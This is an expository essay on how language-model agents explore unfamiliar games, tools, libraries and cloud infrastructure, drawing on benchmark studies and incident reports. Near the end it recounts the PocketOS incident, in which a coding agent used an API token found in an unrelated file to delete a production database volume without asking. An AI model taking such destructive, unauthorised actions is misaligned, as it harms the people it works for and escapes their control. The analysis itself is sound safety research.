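Claude's result calls for some caution because all three simulations have been public for years, and its training data may include descriptions of them. The agent still has to encounter each checkpoint to earn it, but knowing about a simulation can help it decide where to look. The test therefore shows that a strong model can explore these simulations thoroughly without a task, but not how it would do in a setting that nobody has written about.

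### When exploring first helps

The obvious remedy for premature exploitation is to make the agent explore first. Ye and colleagues call their version explore-then-act. The agent explores for a fixed number of steps without a task, then writes a summary of what it found. The summary goes into the prompt of the agent that does the task.

To compare explorers fairly, Ye and colleagues had the same model, Qwen3-4B, do all the tasks with each explorer's summary in turn. Claude Opus 4.5's summaries raised Qwen3-4B's average success rate by 8.6 percentage points, and GPT-4.1's raised it by 2.0. Summaries from the other five models lowered it by 0.7 to 2.2 points. Ye and colleagues attribute the losses to shallow or repetitive exploration, which fills the prompt with incomplete or irrelevant observations.

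A short exploration could also be worse than none. In ALFWorld, summaries from explorers that had only ten steps reduced success, even if the explorers' training had rewarded exploration. An agent told to "look around first" must therefore also be able to tell whether it has seen enough, which the bedroom agent could not do.

Training can improve this. Ye and colleagues alternated between task attempts, rewarded for completion, and free exploration, rewarded by ECC, with five task attempts for each exploration. After this training, Qwen3-4B completed 77.2% of tasks without exploring first and 79.5% when it did. After task training alone, the figures were 73.9% and 73.5%. These gains are modest, but the agents' behaviour changed more. In failed attempts, the rate of recovery from errors rose from zero to 20.1%, and the share of repeated actions fell from 63.4% to 24.9%, so training can remove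 much of this repetition.

They also altered ALFWorld by moving objects, changing what an action requires (for example, a container that is usually open starts closed), and adding objects that resemble the target. Agents trained only on tasks lost much more of their performance than agents also trained to explore. The changes resemble an unusual configuration of a well-known program. However, Ye and colleagues note that real environments are often too large and complex to explore fully before starting work.

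### Exploration collapse

An agent's behaviour can also become less varied as it learns. In *Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on games and tracked success over one attempt (pass@1) and over eight (pass@8). They use the term "exploration collapse" for when pass@1 rises slightly during reinforcement learning while pass@8 falls.

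They measured how unfamiliar each game was by perplexity. For a text of $T$ tokens $x_1,\dots,x_T$, a model's perplexity is

$$\mathrm{PPL}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t\mid x_{<t})\right),$$

where $p(x_t\mid x_{<t})$ is the probability the model gives to each token after seeing the ones before it. A perplexity of 7 means that the model is on average as uncertain as someone choosing among seven equally likely tokens.

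In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, the program prints the board as rows of symbols, with one of seven possible symbols in each cell. Guessing evenly among the seven would give a perplexity of 7. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct had a perplexity of 163.9, because it also gave probability to many tokens that never appear on a board. Its perplexity was 187.1 for FrozenLake, a game about crossing ice without falling into holes, compared with 6 for even guessing. For a small Sudoku, it was 15.5, compared with 5. The model's perplexity was lower for two environments that describe their situations in ordinary English, at 6.0 for ALFWorld and 11.7 for the simulated online shop WebShop.

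In ALFWorld and WebShop, reinforcement learning raised both the share of tasks solved in a single attempt (pass@1) and the share solved within eight attempts (pass@8). On Sokoban, it raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's pass@1 from 16.3% to 25.6% but lowered its pass@8 from 47.3% to 34.0%. After training, the agent solved fewer of the puzzles within eight attempts, but it solved those more reliably. On the rest, it mostly repeated an approach that didn't work.

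This pattern was less regular than the name suggests. On FrozenLake, pass@8 fell for all four small models. On Sokoban, it fell clearly only for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, stayed almost level for a 3-billion-parameter model, and rose for the other two. Most models never solved the Sudoku before training, so their scores on it could not fall. Each result comes from a single training run, and reinforcement learning results can vary greatly by chance.

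Agents can also explore narrowly in familiar environments. ALFWorld is familiar by the perplexity measure, yet the smaller models in Ye and colleagues' test explored it badly.

### Teaching an agent to predict first

Chen, Zhu and colleagues suspected that the small models couldn't read the boards properly or predict what their moves would do. Their method, SPA (Self-exPerience Agent), trains both skills before reinforcement learning begins. The model first plays the game and, before each move, describes the current board and predicts the next one. The researchers replace these descriptions and predictions with the true boards from the simulator, then fine-tune the model on the corrected records. The model also receives the coordinates of the player, boxes and targets as text.

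The table shows results for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on Sokoban, in per cent.

| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@8 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.3 | 47.3 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 25.6 | 34.0 |
| Prediction training, no coordinates | 36.3 | 40.6 |
| Coordinates, no prediction training | 52.7 | 53.9 |
| Full SPA | 59.8 | 69.5 |

Explanations of Sokoban, FrozenLake and Sudoku are easy to find on the Internet, and any large collection of web text probably contains many of them. The result is therefore weaker support than it seems for the idea that agents explore badly because they don't know how a new environment works. The unfamiliarity more likely comes from the way the program writes down the board. Adding coordinates reduced the model's perplexity on Sokoban from 163.9 to 19.6, and this change alone produced 27.1 of the 34.2 points by which SPA beat ordinary reinforcement learning on pass@1.

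When Chen, Zhu and colleagues replaced the coordinates with random ones in the same format, training failed, so the coordinates helped because they were accurate and not just because they were easier to read. Learning to predict moves also helped, both with and without coordinates, so part of the problem was the agent's limited knowledge of the game's dynamics. But some apparent data gaps may arise because a tool reports its state in a form the model can't read well, and a developer could fix those by changing the tool's output.

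SPA is harder to apply where nobody can supply the true state. When the model learned from its own descriptions and predictions instead of the simulator's, it scored 39.2% on pass@1 and 44.2% on pass@8. This was worse than giving it coordinates without any prediction training, because the model had trained on its own mistakes. A simulator can provide the exact position of every box, but the true pressure inside a sealed vessel may be unavailable to both the agent and the people training it.

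The experiment also used small models, which limits what it can show. GPT-OSS-20B, a larger open model, had no training on these games and still reached 45.8% on pass@1 and 84.4% on pass@8 in Sokoban. The SPA-trained model had a higher pass@1 but a lower pass@8. A model trained with SPA on Sokoban also did no better on FrozenLake than one without this training, so it had learned about that game and not how to approach new games in general.

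In a comparison on Sokoban, agents trained with SPA visited 25 distinct states instead of 40, but the share of those states that lay on a successful path rose from 12.5% to 48.0%. Chen, Zhu and colleagues describe this as more useful exploration. It would suit a risky setting well, since the agent sees less of the environment but more of what it needs, though the experiment doesn't measure risk. A Sokoban player can push a box but never pull it, so pushing one into a corner is irreversible, but the only consequence is a lost puzzle.

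### Incomplete information in ordinary work

Agents using business software have many chances to act on incomplete information without noticing. *Aegis* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) examined 142 failed attempts at tasks involving airline bookings, shop orders, files, customer records and medical records, and identified the first step that went wrong in each. It classifies an attempt as an exploration failure if the agent didn't gather the information it needed. Exploration failures made up 30% of failed attempts for GPT-4.1, 27% for GPT-4.1 mini and 29% for o3, a model trained for longer reasoning. In the other attempts, the agent either misused information it already had or reached its limit on turns or text.

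In the medical tasks, the tool that fetched a patient's records returned only some of them by default. Agents often didn't notice and carried on as if they had the full history. In the file tasks, agents lost track of which folder they were in and then ran operations in the wrong one. These mistakes don't look like trial and error, because the commands ran normally and the agent had no error message to make it reconsider.

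Song and colleagues changed the tools instead of the agents. The medical tool now reported, in a single line of output, how many records existed and how many the agent had already retrieved. On the 30 medical tasks they had used to design the changes, GPT-4.1's failures to find needed information fell from ten to zero. Four tasks then failed because the agent used up its allowance, partly by reading more. The improvement suggests that the agent had been able to explore further but hadn't known there was more to find.

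The percentages are shares of failures, so they don't mean that agents explored inadequately in 30% of all tasks. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may notice missing records more often. The study also used well-known kinds of software, so it is better evidence about missing local information than about tools absent from the training data.

### Games without instructions

The clearest test of exploration in strong models is ARC-AGI-3, a collection of interactive games by the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that designs tests of general intelligence. The Foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes games in which the agent sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can use a few keys and sometimes a click. The agent gets no rules or stated goal. It has to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning, then apply this to increasingly difficult levels.

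The designers tried to remove anything an agent could have learned from human culture. The games contain no words, numbers or recognisable pictures, and avoid resembling existing video games. They rely only on very general ideas, such as that objects persist and can collide. The designers also used automated random players to help screen the games. Apart from easy opening levels, they accepted a level only if random play would win it at most once in 10,000 tries. A high score is therefore good evidence that an agent is not exploring at random.

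When ARC-AGI-3 appeared in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50% on the semi-private games, which the ARC Prize Foundation keeps off the Internet and uses to test commercial models. By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% on the same set, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Astra kept compact notes on the positions of objects, the rules it had inferred and its unfinished plans. In a separate test that let it write code, it built a small library of tools for each game. In a maze with guards and patrols, one of these tools compared its predictions with what happened. Astra was deliberately gathering information in a setting where imitating human players could help very little.

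The increase is too large to be noise, and it weakens any general claim that agents cannot explore without relevant human data. But some of it might reflect growing familiarity with the format, because the Foundation released 25 public games in March and later models could have learned from them or from discussion of them. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *Schema* that models whose training data end before the release score at most 30% with the basic official set-up. The semi-private games have mostly different mechanics, so memorising the public ones would not be enough. Still, the Foundation has seen test formats leak into training before. Gemini 3 used the correct colour code of an earlier ARC test in its reasoning, although its prompt mentioned neither the test nor the code.

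### The 99.9% score

Astra also has a much higher score of 99.9% on the same semi-private games. The difference comes from the harness, the software around a model that determines what it sees, what it can do and how much of its earlier work it keeps. ARC Prize's Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes a model writes. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations so that earlier work stays usable.

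Neither harness tells the agent anything about the games, so the extra 37 points came from better memory. Astra scored 96.7% on the Provider Adapter even with its reasoning effort set to "none". OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports an earlier experiment with a similar result, in which GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% once the harness retained the model's reasoning and condensed old messages. The official harness at the time discarded the reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages when the record grew too long. OpenAI has an interest in showing its models at their best, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra are consistent with this explanation.

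An agent that forgets why it tried something is likely to try it again. The model may have learned from the failure and then lost what it learned, which an observer could mistake for an inability to learn. Poor results in older tests of exploration, including those with simple harnesses, may therefore partly reflect poor memory. A company could also make a capable agent explore badly by deploying it with poor memory.

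Models should be compared using the same harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, which is still a very large improvement. For someone deploying Astra with its memory features on, the 99.9% score is more relevant.

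Neither score shows how agents would do in less tidy settings. ARC Prize says that Astra meets the standard the benchmark was meant to set, but also that the games have a narrow format, deterministic rules and fixed goals, and do not represent the complexity of the real world. The games also contain no words or familiar symbols, which are an important source of wrong assumptions elsewhere. For example, a button labelled "Clear" might delete the record behind a form instead of just emptying the fields. Astra has shown that it can learn rules for which it has no strong expectations, but this doesn't show that it would notice when a strong expectation is wrong.

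### Carrying on after a failed prediction

Zeng and colleagues' work gives some evidence about that second ability. Their harness, Schema, has the agent write its theory of a game as a program that predicts the result of each action. The harness checks the program against everything that has happened so far, lets the agent use it to search for a plan, and carries out the plan one move at a time. If a result differs from the prediction, the harness cancels the rest of the plan and shows the agent what happened.

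They removed each of these parts in turn, using Claude Opus 4.8 on the ten public games that took people the most actions. Without the check during execution, the score fell from 72.9% to 52.4%, the largest drop from any single change. In one game, the agent had to carry a symbol to a goal before its energy ran out. It assumed it could refuel more than once at the same station, but each station worked only once. After the first failed prediction, it made another 42 moves, went back to an empty station and ran out of energy. Across the ten games, 58% of all actions came after a prediction in the same plan had failed.

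That figure is partly due to the set-up, because the agent commits to a series of moves in advance and nothing interrupts it when the check is missing. But many real agents also work this way, such as when they write a script with 20 commands and run it all at once. The energy game is a harmless example of an agent acting confidently on a wrong assumption. The assumption was sensible, but the agent continued with its plan even though contrary evidence arrived in time to change it.

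The full version of Schema raised Claude Fable 5's score on the 25 public games to 99.2%, from 58.7% with an ordinary coding harness. The Foundation does not accept scores on public games as evidence of progress, because harness designers can study the games first. Comparisons between versions of Schema are more informative, because every version had the same advantage.

### Does the score count harm?

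Fewer moves suggest better exploration, but they don't necessarily mean safer exploration. ARC-AGI-3 scores each completed level by

$$S=\min\left(1.15,\frac{h}{a}\right)^2,$$

where $a$ is the number of actions the agent took and $h$ is the number a median human player needed. If people need 10 actions and the agent needs 100, it gets 1% for that level. A level it doesn't complete scores zero. Later levels count for more in the total, and thinking costs nothing because only actions in the game count.

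The score has no separate penalty for harm. The Foundation treated risk as a resource an agent might use up and decided to include it in the action count, because fewer actions mean less exposure to hazards. This reasoning holds if all actions are about equally dangerous, as in the accident model, where $h$ is a constant chance of an accident per attempt, but it fails if one route is short and dangerous and another is longer but safe. In a game with several lives, an agent that loses one and finishes in 20 moves gets the same score as an agent that finishes in 20 moves without losing any. Some games also let agents undo actions, which production databases often do not.

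Astra took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels when it ran on the Provider Adapter harness at its highest reasoning effort. This is good evidence that it needs little trial and error in such games, and so would have fewer chances to cause an accident, but the result doesn't show how dangerous each action is. Other researchers have adopted similar scores. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) applies a squared action ratio to a set of maze tasks, again with no term for damage.

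DiG-bench, another set of games with hidden rules, comes closer to counting harm because agents can lose lives for mistakes. In one game, the agent tests strings of characters against a secret rule, then has to classify new strings, losing a life for each wrong answer. Zeng and colleagues ran GPT-6 Astra on the 21 public games at medium reasoning effort. With the basic harness, it won 11 games and lost 96 lives. With Schema, it won 19 and lost 34. The more successful agent also lost fewer lives, as the argument from demonstrations at scale would predict of better models in general. But the designers expect players to lose some lives, and an agent that treated a customer's data as equally expendable would be dangerous even if it lost very little of it.

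Rewards for exploration can make this problem worse. In Ye and colleagues' tests, an agent gets credit for discovering an action only after successfully carrying it out, and none for recognising that an action would be harmful and not taking it. Liu and colleagues give their agent a bonus of $1/n$ for reaching a sufficiently new state, where $n$ is the number of similar states it has seen before. A state in which something has just broken could easily qualify. Both rewards are reasonable in a simulator, but for agents that explore in practice, Ye and colleagues recommend permission controls, monitoring, constrained environments and human oversight of high-stakes actions.

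## Unfamiliar software tools and interfaces

Most software contains a lot of text, unlike the games in ARC-AGI-3, which contain no words. A tool has a name, usually a description and sometimes a manual. An agent that interprets these correctly can use them in place of demonstrations, but they can also mislead it about what the tool does.

### One call to an unknown tool

Suppose a museum keeps its collection in a catalogue program that no public text describes. A curator asks an agent to record that vase 4127 has moved to room 7. The program offers three tools: `search_objects`, `get_object` and `update_object`. The last has the description "Updates an object" and takes two arguments, `id` and `fields`.

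The agent reads the names and descriptions first. It has never seen this program, but its training data contained thousands of others with search, get and update commands, so it picks `update_object`. It guesses that `id` should be 4127 and that `fields` should be a list of field names and new values. It enters the room as the number 7, and the program rejects the call because rooms have to be text. The agent puts quotation marks around the 7 and tries again. The program replies "Object 4127 updated", and the agent tells the curator the job is done.

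The analogy with other programs helped the agent find the right tool immediately and get the arguments right after one harmless error. But in many programs, an update changes only the fields that the caller lists. This one replaces the whole record, so the vase's record has lost its donor, insurance value and description. The program returned an error message when the agent guessed the argument wrong, but it confirmed the update that erased these fields.

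Calling `get_object` afterwards would have shown the blank fields. Calling it beforehand would have been better, because the agent could then have restored the old values. Without those values or a backup, the loss is permanent. The agent couldn't safely practise on other records, since each test would blank another one.

*Experience Rot* (2026) uses similar traps to test agents. One calendar tool's documentation describes an event's duration only as "Length of the event (required)", but the tool treats the number as minutes in one version and seconds in another. Another tool takes the month as an integer, with January as 1 in one version and 0 in the other. An agent that enters 3 for March in the second version gets April and no error message. The tools for reading records return the month by name, so an agent that checks its entry can find the mistake.

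### Unknown tools in MCP-Universe

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in late 2024, makes it easier to connect agents to new tools. A program called an MCP server sends the agent each tool's name, description and argument format, and the agent calls the tools through messages in a common format. The standard specifies how to make a call, but a tool's description may not mention everything the tool will do.

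*MCP-Universe* (Luo, Shen and colleagues, August 2025) tested agents on 231 tasks using 11 real MCP servers, including ones for Google Maps, GitHub, Yahoo Finance and the 3D design program Blender. The best model tested, GPT-5, completed 43.72% of the tasks. Agents often misused the tools. For example, the Yahoo Finance server returns a stock price only if the start and end dates differ, but the models frequently entered the same date for both and got an error.

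Luo and colleagues therefore added a free exploration phase, a version of explore-then-act, in which the model could use the tools however it liked before applying what it had learned to the tasks. GPT-4.1's success rate in browser automation rose by 7.69 percentage points to 30.77%, and Claude 4.0 Sonnet's in financial analysis rose by 7.5 points to 62.5%. But GPT-4.1 did not improve in financial analysis, and Claude got worse at browser automation. The benchmark has 39 browser tasks and 40 financial ones, so each gain is only three more completed tasks, and chance could explain much of the pattern.

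The low scores are not all due to unfamiliar tools. Luo and colleagues replaced any task that models could consistently solve within five tries, so the benchmark is hard by design. The number of tools also mattered. When they connected seven servers with 94 tools, most of them irrelevant to the task, Claude's success rate on location tasks fell from 22.22% to 11.11%, even though the tools it needed had not changed.

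### Wasted calls and useful trials

Developers usually want agents to make fewer tool calls, because each one takes time and money. In *ToolCompass*, Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied how this preference affects agents that later encounter new tools. They trained agents in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps, on tasks that did not need its versions of Amazon and Gmail. They then tested the agents on 168 tasks with the familiar apps and 417 tasks that required Amazon or Gmail.

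GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, gives every tool call in a successful attempt the same credit, so it rewards wasted calls along with useful ones. MatchTIR instead gives credit for calls that match a reference solution, which discourages waste but also discourages trying anything the reference doesn't contain. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed by two sizes of the model Qwen3.5, and includes ToolCompass, the method Fang and colleagues propose.

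| Training | 4B, familiar apps | 4B, unseen apps | 9B, familiar apps | 9B, unseen apps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 58.3 | 56.8 | 70.8 | 61.2 |
| MatchTIR | 69.1 | 54.0 | 75.6 | 58.3 |
| ToolCompass | 70.6 | 64.8 | 78.2 | 70.0 |

MatchTIR did better than GRPO with familiar apps and worse with unseen ones. On tasks with unseen apps, it reduced the average number of calls from 31.55 to 20.87, but the number of useful trials also fell, from 10.47 to 4.21.

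ToolCompass tries to direct trials towards plausible tools without penalising the trials themselves. Fang and colleagues noticed that after GRPO training, the model's internal representations of calls clustered by app. A search in Amazon was closer to a deletion in Amazon than to a search in Spotify, which gave the agent little help with a new app. To change this, they had a language model sort the training tools into 14 functions, such as reading a list, deleting an object or moving money. ToolCompass turns the representation of each call into a vector $\mathbf z$ of length 1 and keeps a direction $\boldsymbol\mu_k$ for each function $k$, which is a running average of the calls that perform it. The probability that a call performs function $k$ is then

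$$p(k\mid\mathbf z)=\frac{\exp(\boldsymbol\mu_k^{\top}\mathbf z/\tau)}{\sum_j\exp(\boldsymbol\mu_j^{\top}\mathbf z/\tau)}.$$

The product $\boldsymbol\mu_k^{\top}\mathbf z$ is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, so it is 1 if they point the same way. The constant $\tau$, which Fang and colleagues set to 0.4, controls how sharply the probability depends on the angle. If there were only two functions, with cosines of 0.9 and 0.1, the first would have a probability of about 88%. Training raises the probability of the correct function and moves the functions' vectors apart, while ordinary reinforcement learning still rewards completed tasks.

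Agents trained this way made 26.51 calls per task with the unseen apps. They made 12.61 useful trials, more than the GRPO agents, and 4.07 unproductive ones, compared with 12.75 for GRPO. ToolCompass's lead over the best competing method was smaller than its lead over GRPO. With the 9B model, it reached 70.0% with the unseen apps, compared with 67.2% for a method called LOOP. Fang and colleagues also held out five subject areas, including health and sports, from a second benchmark, FTRL. ToolCompass scored nearly four points higher than GRPO there, but the test had only 32 queries.

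Developers can also train agents directly to try tools out. *Teaching LLMs to Learn Tool Trialing and Execution through Environment Interaction* (2026) reports that agents trained this way kept getting more answers right as they made more calls to unfamiliar tools, while the comparison methods levelled off. When Fang and colleagues ran the same method on AppWorld, it beat GRPO by only 0.7 points with the unseen apps.

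Sorting tools by function wouldn't necessarily have saved the museum's records. It might help an agent find `update_object` sooner, but it wouldn't give the agent any more reason to suspect that this update replaces the whole record. The agent might even have less reason to suspect it, because the training encourages it to treat all updates alike.

Fang and colleagues also tested two models from spring 2026 without any extra training. GPT-5.5 completed 70.2% of the tasks in the first group and 63.1% of those that needed Amazon or Gmail, and Claude Opus 4.8 completed 70.8% and 58.5%. These rates are well above the 2025 results on MCP-Universe, but the tasks are different, so the increase doesn't measure progress. Nobody deliberately withheld Amazon and Gmail from these two models, so their lower scores in the second group suggest that its tasks are harder. This probably also explains part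 of the Qwen models' drop with unseen apps. The comparison between MatchTIR and GRPO still holds, since both did the same tasks.

### Changing the names of tools

Researchers can separate unfamiliarity from difficulty by changing an interface while keeping the task the same. *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) did this in 16 simulated environments by replacing the names of actions with synonyms or meaningless symbols. The actions worked as before, and the agent still received a detailed description of each. The table shows some of the scores.

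| Environment and agent | Original names | Synonyms | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop, GPT-3.5 | 46.0 | 56.4 | 50.5 |
| WebShop, GPT-5-mini | 36.2 | 34.2 | 1.3 |
| WebShop, AgentLM-14B | 61.2 | 4.4 | 3.1 |
| ALFWorld, Qwen3-14B | 50.5 | 49.0 | 45.0 |
| ALFWorld, Qwen3-14B trained on recordings | 55.0 | 44.0 | 36.0 |

AgentLM-14B had also trained on recordings of a stronger model doing tasks with the original names. After the renaming, agents trained this way sometimes kept using the old action names, although the prompt contained the new ones. In ALFWorld, the trained version of Qwen3-14B scored higher with the old names than the untrained version did, but lower with the new ones.

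Models without this training mostly coped, with exceptions such as GPT-5-mini with symbols. A new name is therefore only a small data gap if the agent has a good description. The results also suggest that demonstrations don't always make agents safer in unfamiliar settings, because recordings from a single interface can give an agent such strong expectations that it ignores the documentation. In these tests, using an old name only produced an invalid call. The museum's program is more dangerous because it keeps the familiar name but changes its effect.

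### Changed libraries and the limits of documentation

Something similar happens when a new version of a software library changes what a familiar function accepts or returns. In *When LLMs Lag Behind*, Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 270 changes to popular Python libraries, all released after the training cutoffs of 11 models. Some functions were new, some had changed, and others had a new recommended replacement. The models had to write working examples of the current usage.

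With only a short description of the change, 74.64% of answers made some use of it, and 42.55% of those ran successfully. Full documentation raised these figures to 92.87% and 66.36%. Multiplying the averages gives a rough overall success rate of 32% without the documentation and 62% with it. Asking the models to reason first and then check their code against the documentation raised the share of code that ran from 66% to about 74%.

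Documentation therefore closed much of the gap, but even with full documentation, the models ignored the change for about 13% of modified functions, compared with 3% of new ones. This fits the idea that knowledge of the old version interferes. Ashik and colleagues also report that code for modified functions was the least likely to run, but the difference from new functions comes almost entirely from one model, CodeLlama-13B. Without that model, code for both kinds of function ran about 63% of the time. The strongest model in the study was GPT-4o mini, so current models may well do much better.

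An agent may also need background knowledge to benefit from documentation. *Beyond Synthetic Benchmarks* (2025) compared code written before and after the models' training cutoff, and found that descriptions of what the code should do helped more with the older code. Retrieved examples of other code helped most when the documentation explained the code's purpose but not how to write it. Such examples are close to demonstrations, so they can provide some of what a description lacks. However, GPT-5 did worse with the examples.

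A precise format for tool descriptions doesn't help much if the agent doesn't know what to do. In a small pilot with one model, *Schema First Tool APIs for LLM Agents* (2026) found that formal definitions of a tool's arguments led to fewer malformed calls than prose descriptions did, but the agent completed none of its tasks with either.

### Rare programming languages

The largest performance gap between familiar and unfamiliar interfaces is in programming languages that hardly anyone uses. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tested five models on the same 80 problems in Python, JavaScript and five esoteric languages, which are designed to be strange. In Whitespace, for instance, only spaces, tabs and line breaks have meaning. The best models solved every problem in Python and JavaScript, but their highest score in an esoteric language was 11.2%, by GPT-5.4 in Befunge-98. No model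 solved any problem in Whitespace.

The prompts contained full documentation for each language, but this did not close the gap. Adding three solved examples improved the average by only 0.8 percentage points. In Whitespace, Unlambda and Shakespeare, most programs failed before they could start. In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, the models often wrote valid programs that did the wrong thing.

But difficulty also varies in this experiment, because solutions to the same problems are much harder to write in a language like Brainfuck, which has only eight commands. Sharma and Chopra counted 2,028 public code repositories for Brainfuck on GitHub and 86 for Befunge-98, yet the best score was higher in Befunge-98. So the amount of public code alone doesn't explain the results.

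The models in that study had at most five rounds of feedback on each problem. *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, 2026) then tested six agents that could edit files and run code freely. In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, the strongest agents, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, often wrote Python programs to generate the code instead of writing it directly. They then debugged those programs, which let them work in a familiar language. Neither a written explanation of the strategy nor extra attempts helped weaker agents much.

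*Bridging the Knowledge Void* (2026) proposes a more systematic version of learning by testing, in which an agent searches a language's manual and runs code to check its understanding. Both approaches rely on a private copy of the system where mistakes do no harm, so they suit a programming language like Brainfuck but not a payment service that an agent can only test by sending real payments.

### Measuring harmful side effects

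Luo, Fang, Gu and their colleagues measured how well agents did their tasks, and the programming studies measured whether code ran or gave the right output. None of these studies reports how much damage the agents did.

Wang (2026), in *Callability Is Not Operability*, did count harmful side effects. In one type of failure, an agent sends a request, such as a payment, and the server carries it out but the reply gets lost. The agent sees only a timeout. If the payment went through, sending it again pays the bill twice, and if it didn't, doing nothing leaves the bill unpaid. Let $h$ and $h'$ be the two possible histories, $\Gamma$ what the interface shows the agent, and $A^{\text{safe}}$ the set of safe next actions. The agent cannot be sure of acting safely when

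$$\Gamma(h)=\Gamma(h')\quad\text{and}\quad A^{\text{safe}}(h)\cap A^{\text{safe}}(h')=\varnothing.$$

When an agent can't tell whether a payment went through, it may pay twice if it tries again and leave the payment unmade if it doesn't. Experience with every payment system would help the agent guess which outcome is more likely, but it still couldn't be sure. The interface can solve the problem by letting the agent check whether the payment went through, or by making repeated requests harmless, for example by numbering each payment and ignoring duplicates.

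Wang tested agents from three model families, changing the interface while keeping the task, software and failure the same. Protections against repeated and outdated requests reduced duplicate effects by 56.9 percentage points and unsafe changes by 50 points. Letting agents verify the outcome reduced false claims about it by 27.8 points, though the reduction varied greatly between models. Wang caused the failures deliberately, so these figures don't measure how often such accidents happen in ordinary use. The experiment also varied what the interface told the agent, not how familiar the interface was. The museum could still add a similar protection by having `update_object` list the fields it is about to clear and ask for confirmation.

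User reports suggest that familiar tools can be dangerous too. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that the model's mistakes contributed to 168 of them. In 27 reports, the model used a tool incorrectly. One agent wiped a drive because it put quotation marks in the wrong place. Another tried to delete a file named "~" and deleted the user's home directory instead, because that is what the symbol normally means on a command line. File commands are among the best-documented tools, so good coverage did not prevent these accidents. But agents use these commands constantly, and a collection of reports can't show whether an unfamiliar tool would be more dangerous per use.

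## Live infrastructure with unknown local configuration

A cloud platform rents out servers, storage and databases, which customers control by sending commands. Platforms publish manuals, and their users publish tutorials and questions, so a pretrained model may be able to describe exactly what a command does. But whether the command is safe also depends on how the customer has configured its system, and customers rarely publish their configurations.

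Suppose an agent is about to delete a volume (a virtual disk). The volume may hold only test data, or it may hold a company's live orders. The credential that gives the agent permission may work only in the test system or throughout the company's account. Backups may be with another provider or on the same disk. Public training data can't supply these facts about a private installation, so the agent has to look them up or ask someone.

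From general knowledge, the agent can only estimate how likely a given configuration is. Suppose 98 companies in 100 keep test data and live data on separate volumes. A model that has learned this figure still can't tell whether it is working for one of the other two. If it deletes a test volume at each of 50 companies without checking what uses it, the chance that it destroys live data at least once is $1-0.98^{50}$, or about 64%. A command that lists what uses the volume could remove most of this risk. If a wrong deletion would cost \$100,000, an agent that is 98% sure should be willing to spend up to \$2,000 on a conclusive check.

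### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026, an agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software handles bookings, payments and customer records for car rental firms. The company's founder, Jer Crane, published the most detailed account the next day in a post titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

The agent was the coding tool Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in staging, a separate environment for testing changes before customers see them, when it ran into a credential mismatch. Crane writes that it decided on its own to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume at Railway, the company's cloud platform.

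To do that, the agent needed an API token, a string of characters that lets a program send commands to a service. It found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and he writes that he had no idea it could also delete volumes. The agent used it to send a single request containing the `volumeDelete` command and the volume's identifier. Railway's system deleted the volume without asking for confirmation. According to Crane, it took nine seconds.

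The volume's backups disappeared too, and the most recent copy PocketOS could still restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers arrived at rental firms to collect cars, and the firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

Both Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, confirmed that PocketOS got its data back, according to Leib (2026) in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*. Cooper said the recovery took 30 minutes once he made contact with Crane. But PocketOS had already been working from the old backup for two days, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) describes the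 recovery as apparently complete.

The deletion was still an accident, because the disruption to PocketOS and its customers was real harm. Crane also couldn't reverse it himself; only Railway could, and more than 30 hours later the company hadn't been able to tell him whether recovery was possible.

### Public facts and private ones

Some of what the agent needed to know was public. Railway's documentation already contained the warning "Wiping a volume deletes all backups." The company's guide to Postgres, a widely used database program, adds that these backups do not protect against deleting the volume itself. For that, Railway recommends logical dumps, which are exports of the database's contents. Before the PocketOS deletion, a user named tlonny had asked about this danger on Railway's forum, in *Is there a way to protect PG backups (from volume wipe)*. The user often wiped test volumes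 and worried about wiping the live one by mistake and losing its backups too. A model could have learned about this danger in training, or an agent could have read about it on the day.

Crane writes that every Railway token has full powers. In Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab replies that customers can limit a token to one workspace, one project or one environment within a project. The token in this case had access to the whole account, the broadest level, although Abdelwahab concedes that Railway didn't make the choice obvious. Crane's complaint is partly justified, because Abdelwahab describes ways to restrict where a token works but mentions no way to restrict it to one kind of operation, such as managing domains. Still, a token limited to staging would not have worked on a production volume.

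Crane was wrong about what the token could do, so an agent that asked him about its permissions might have got the wrong answer. If it had instead asked him whether to delete the volume, he could have refused without knowing anything about tokens.

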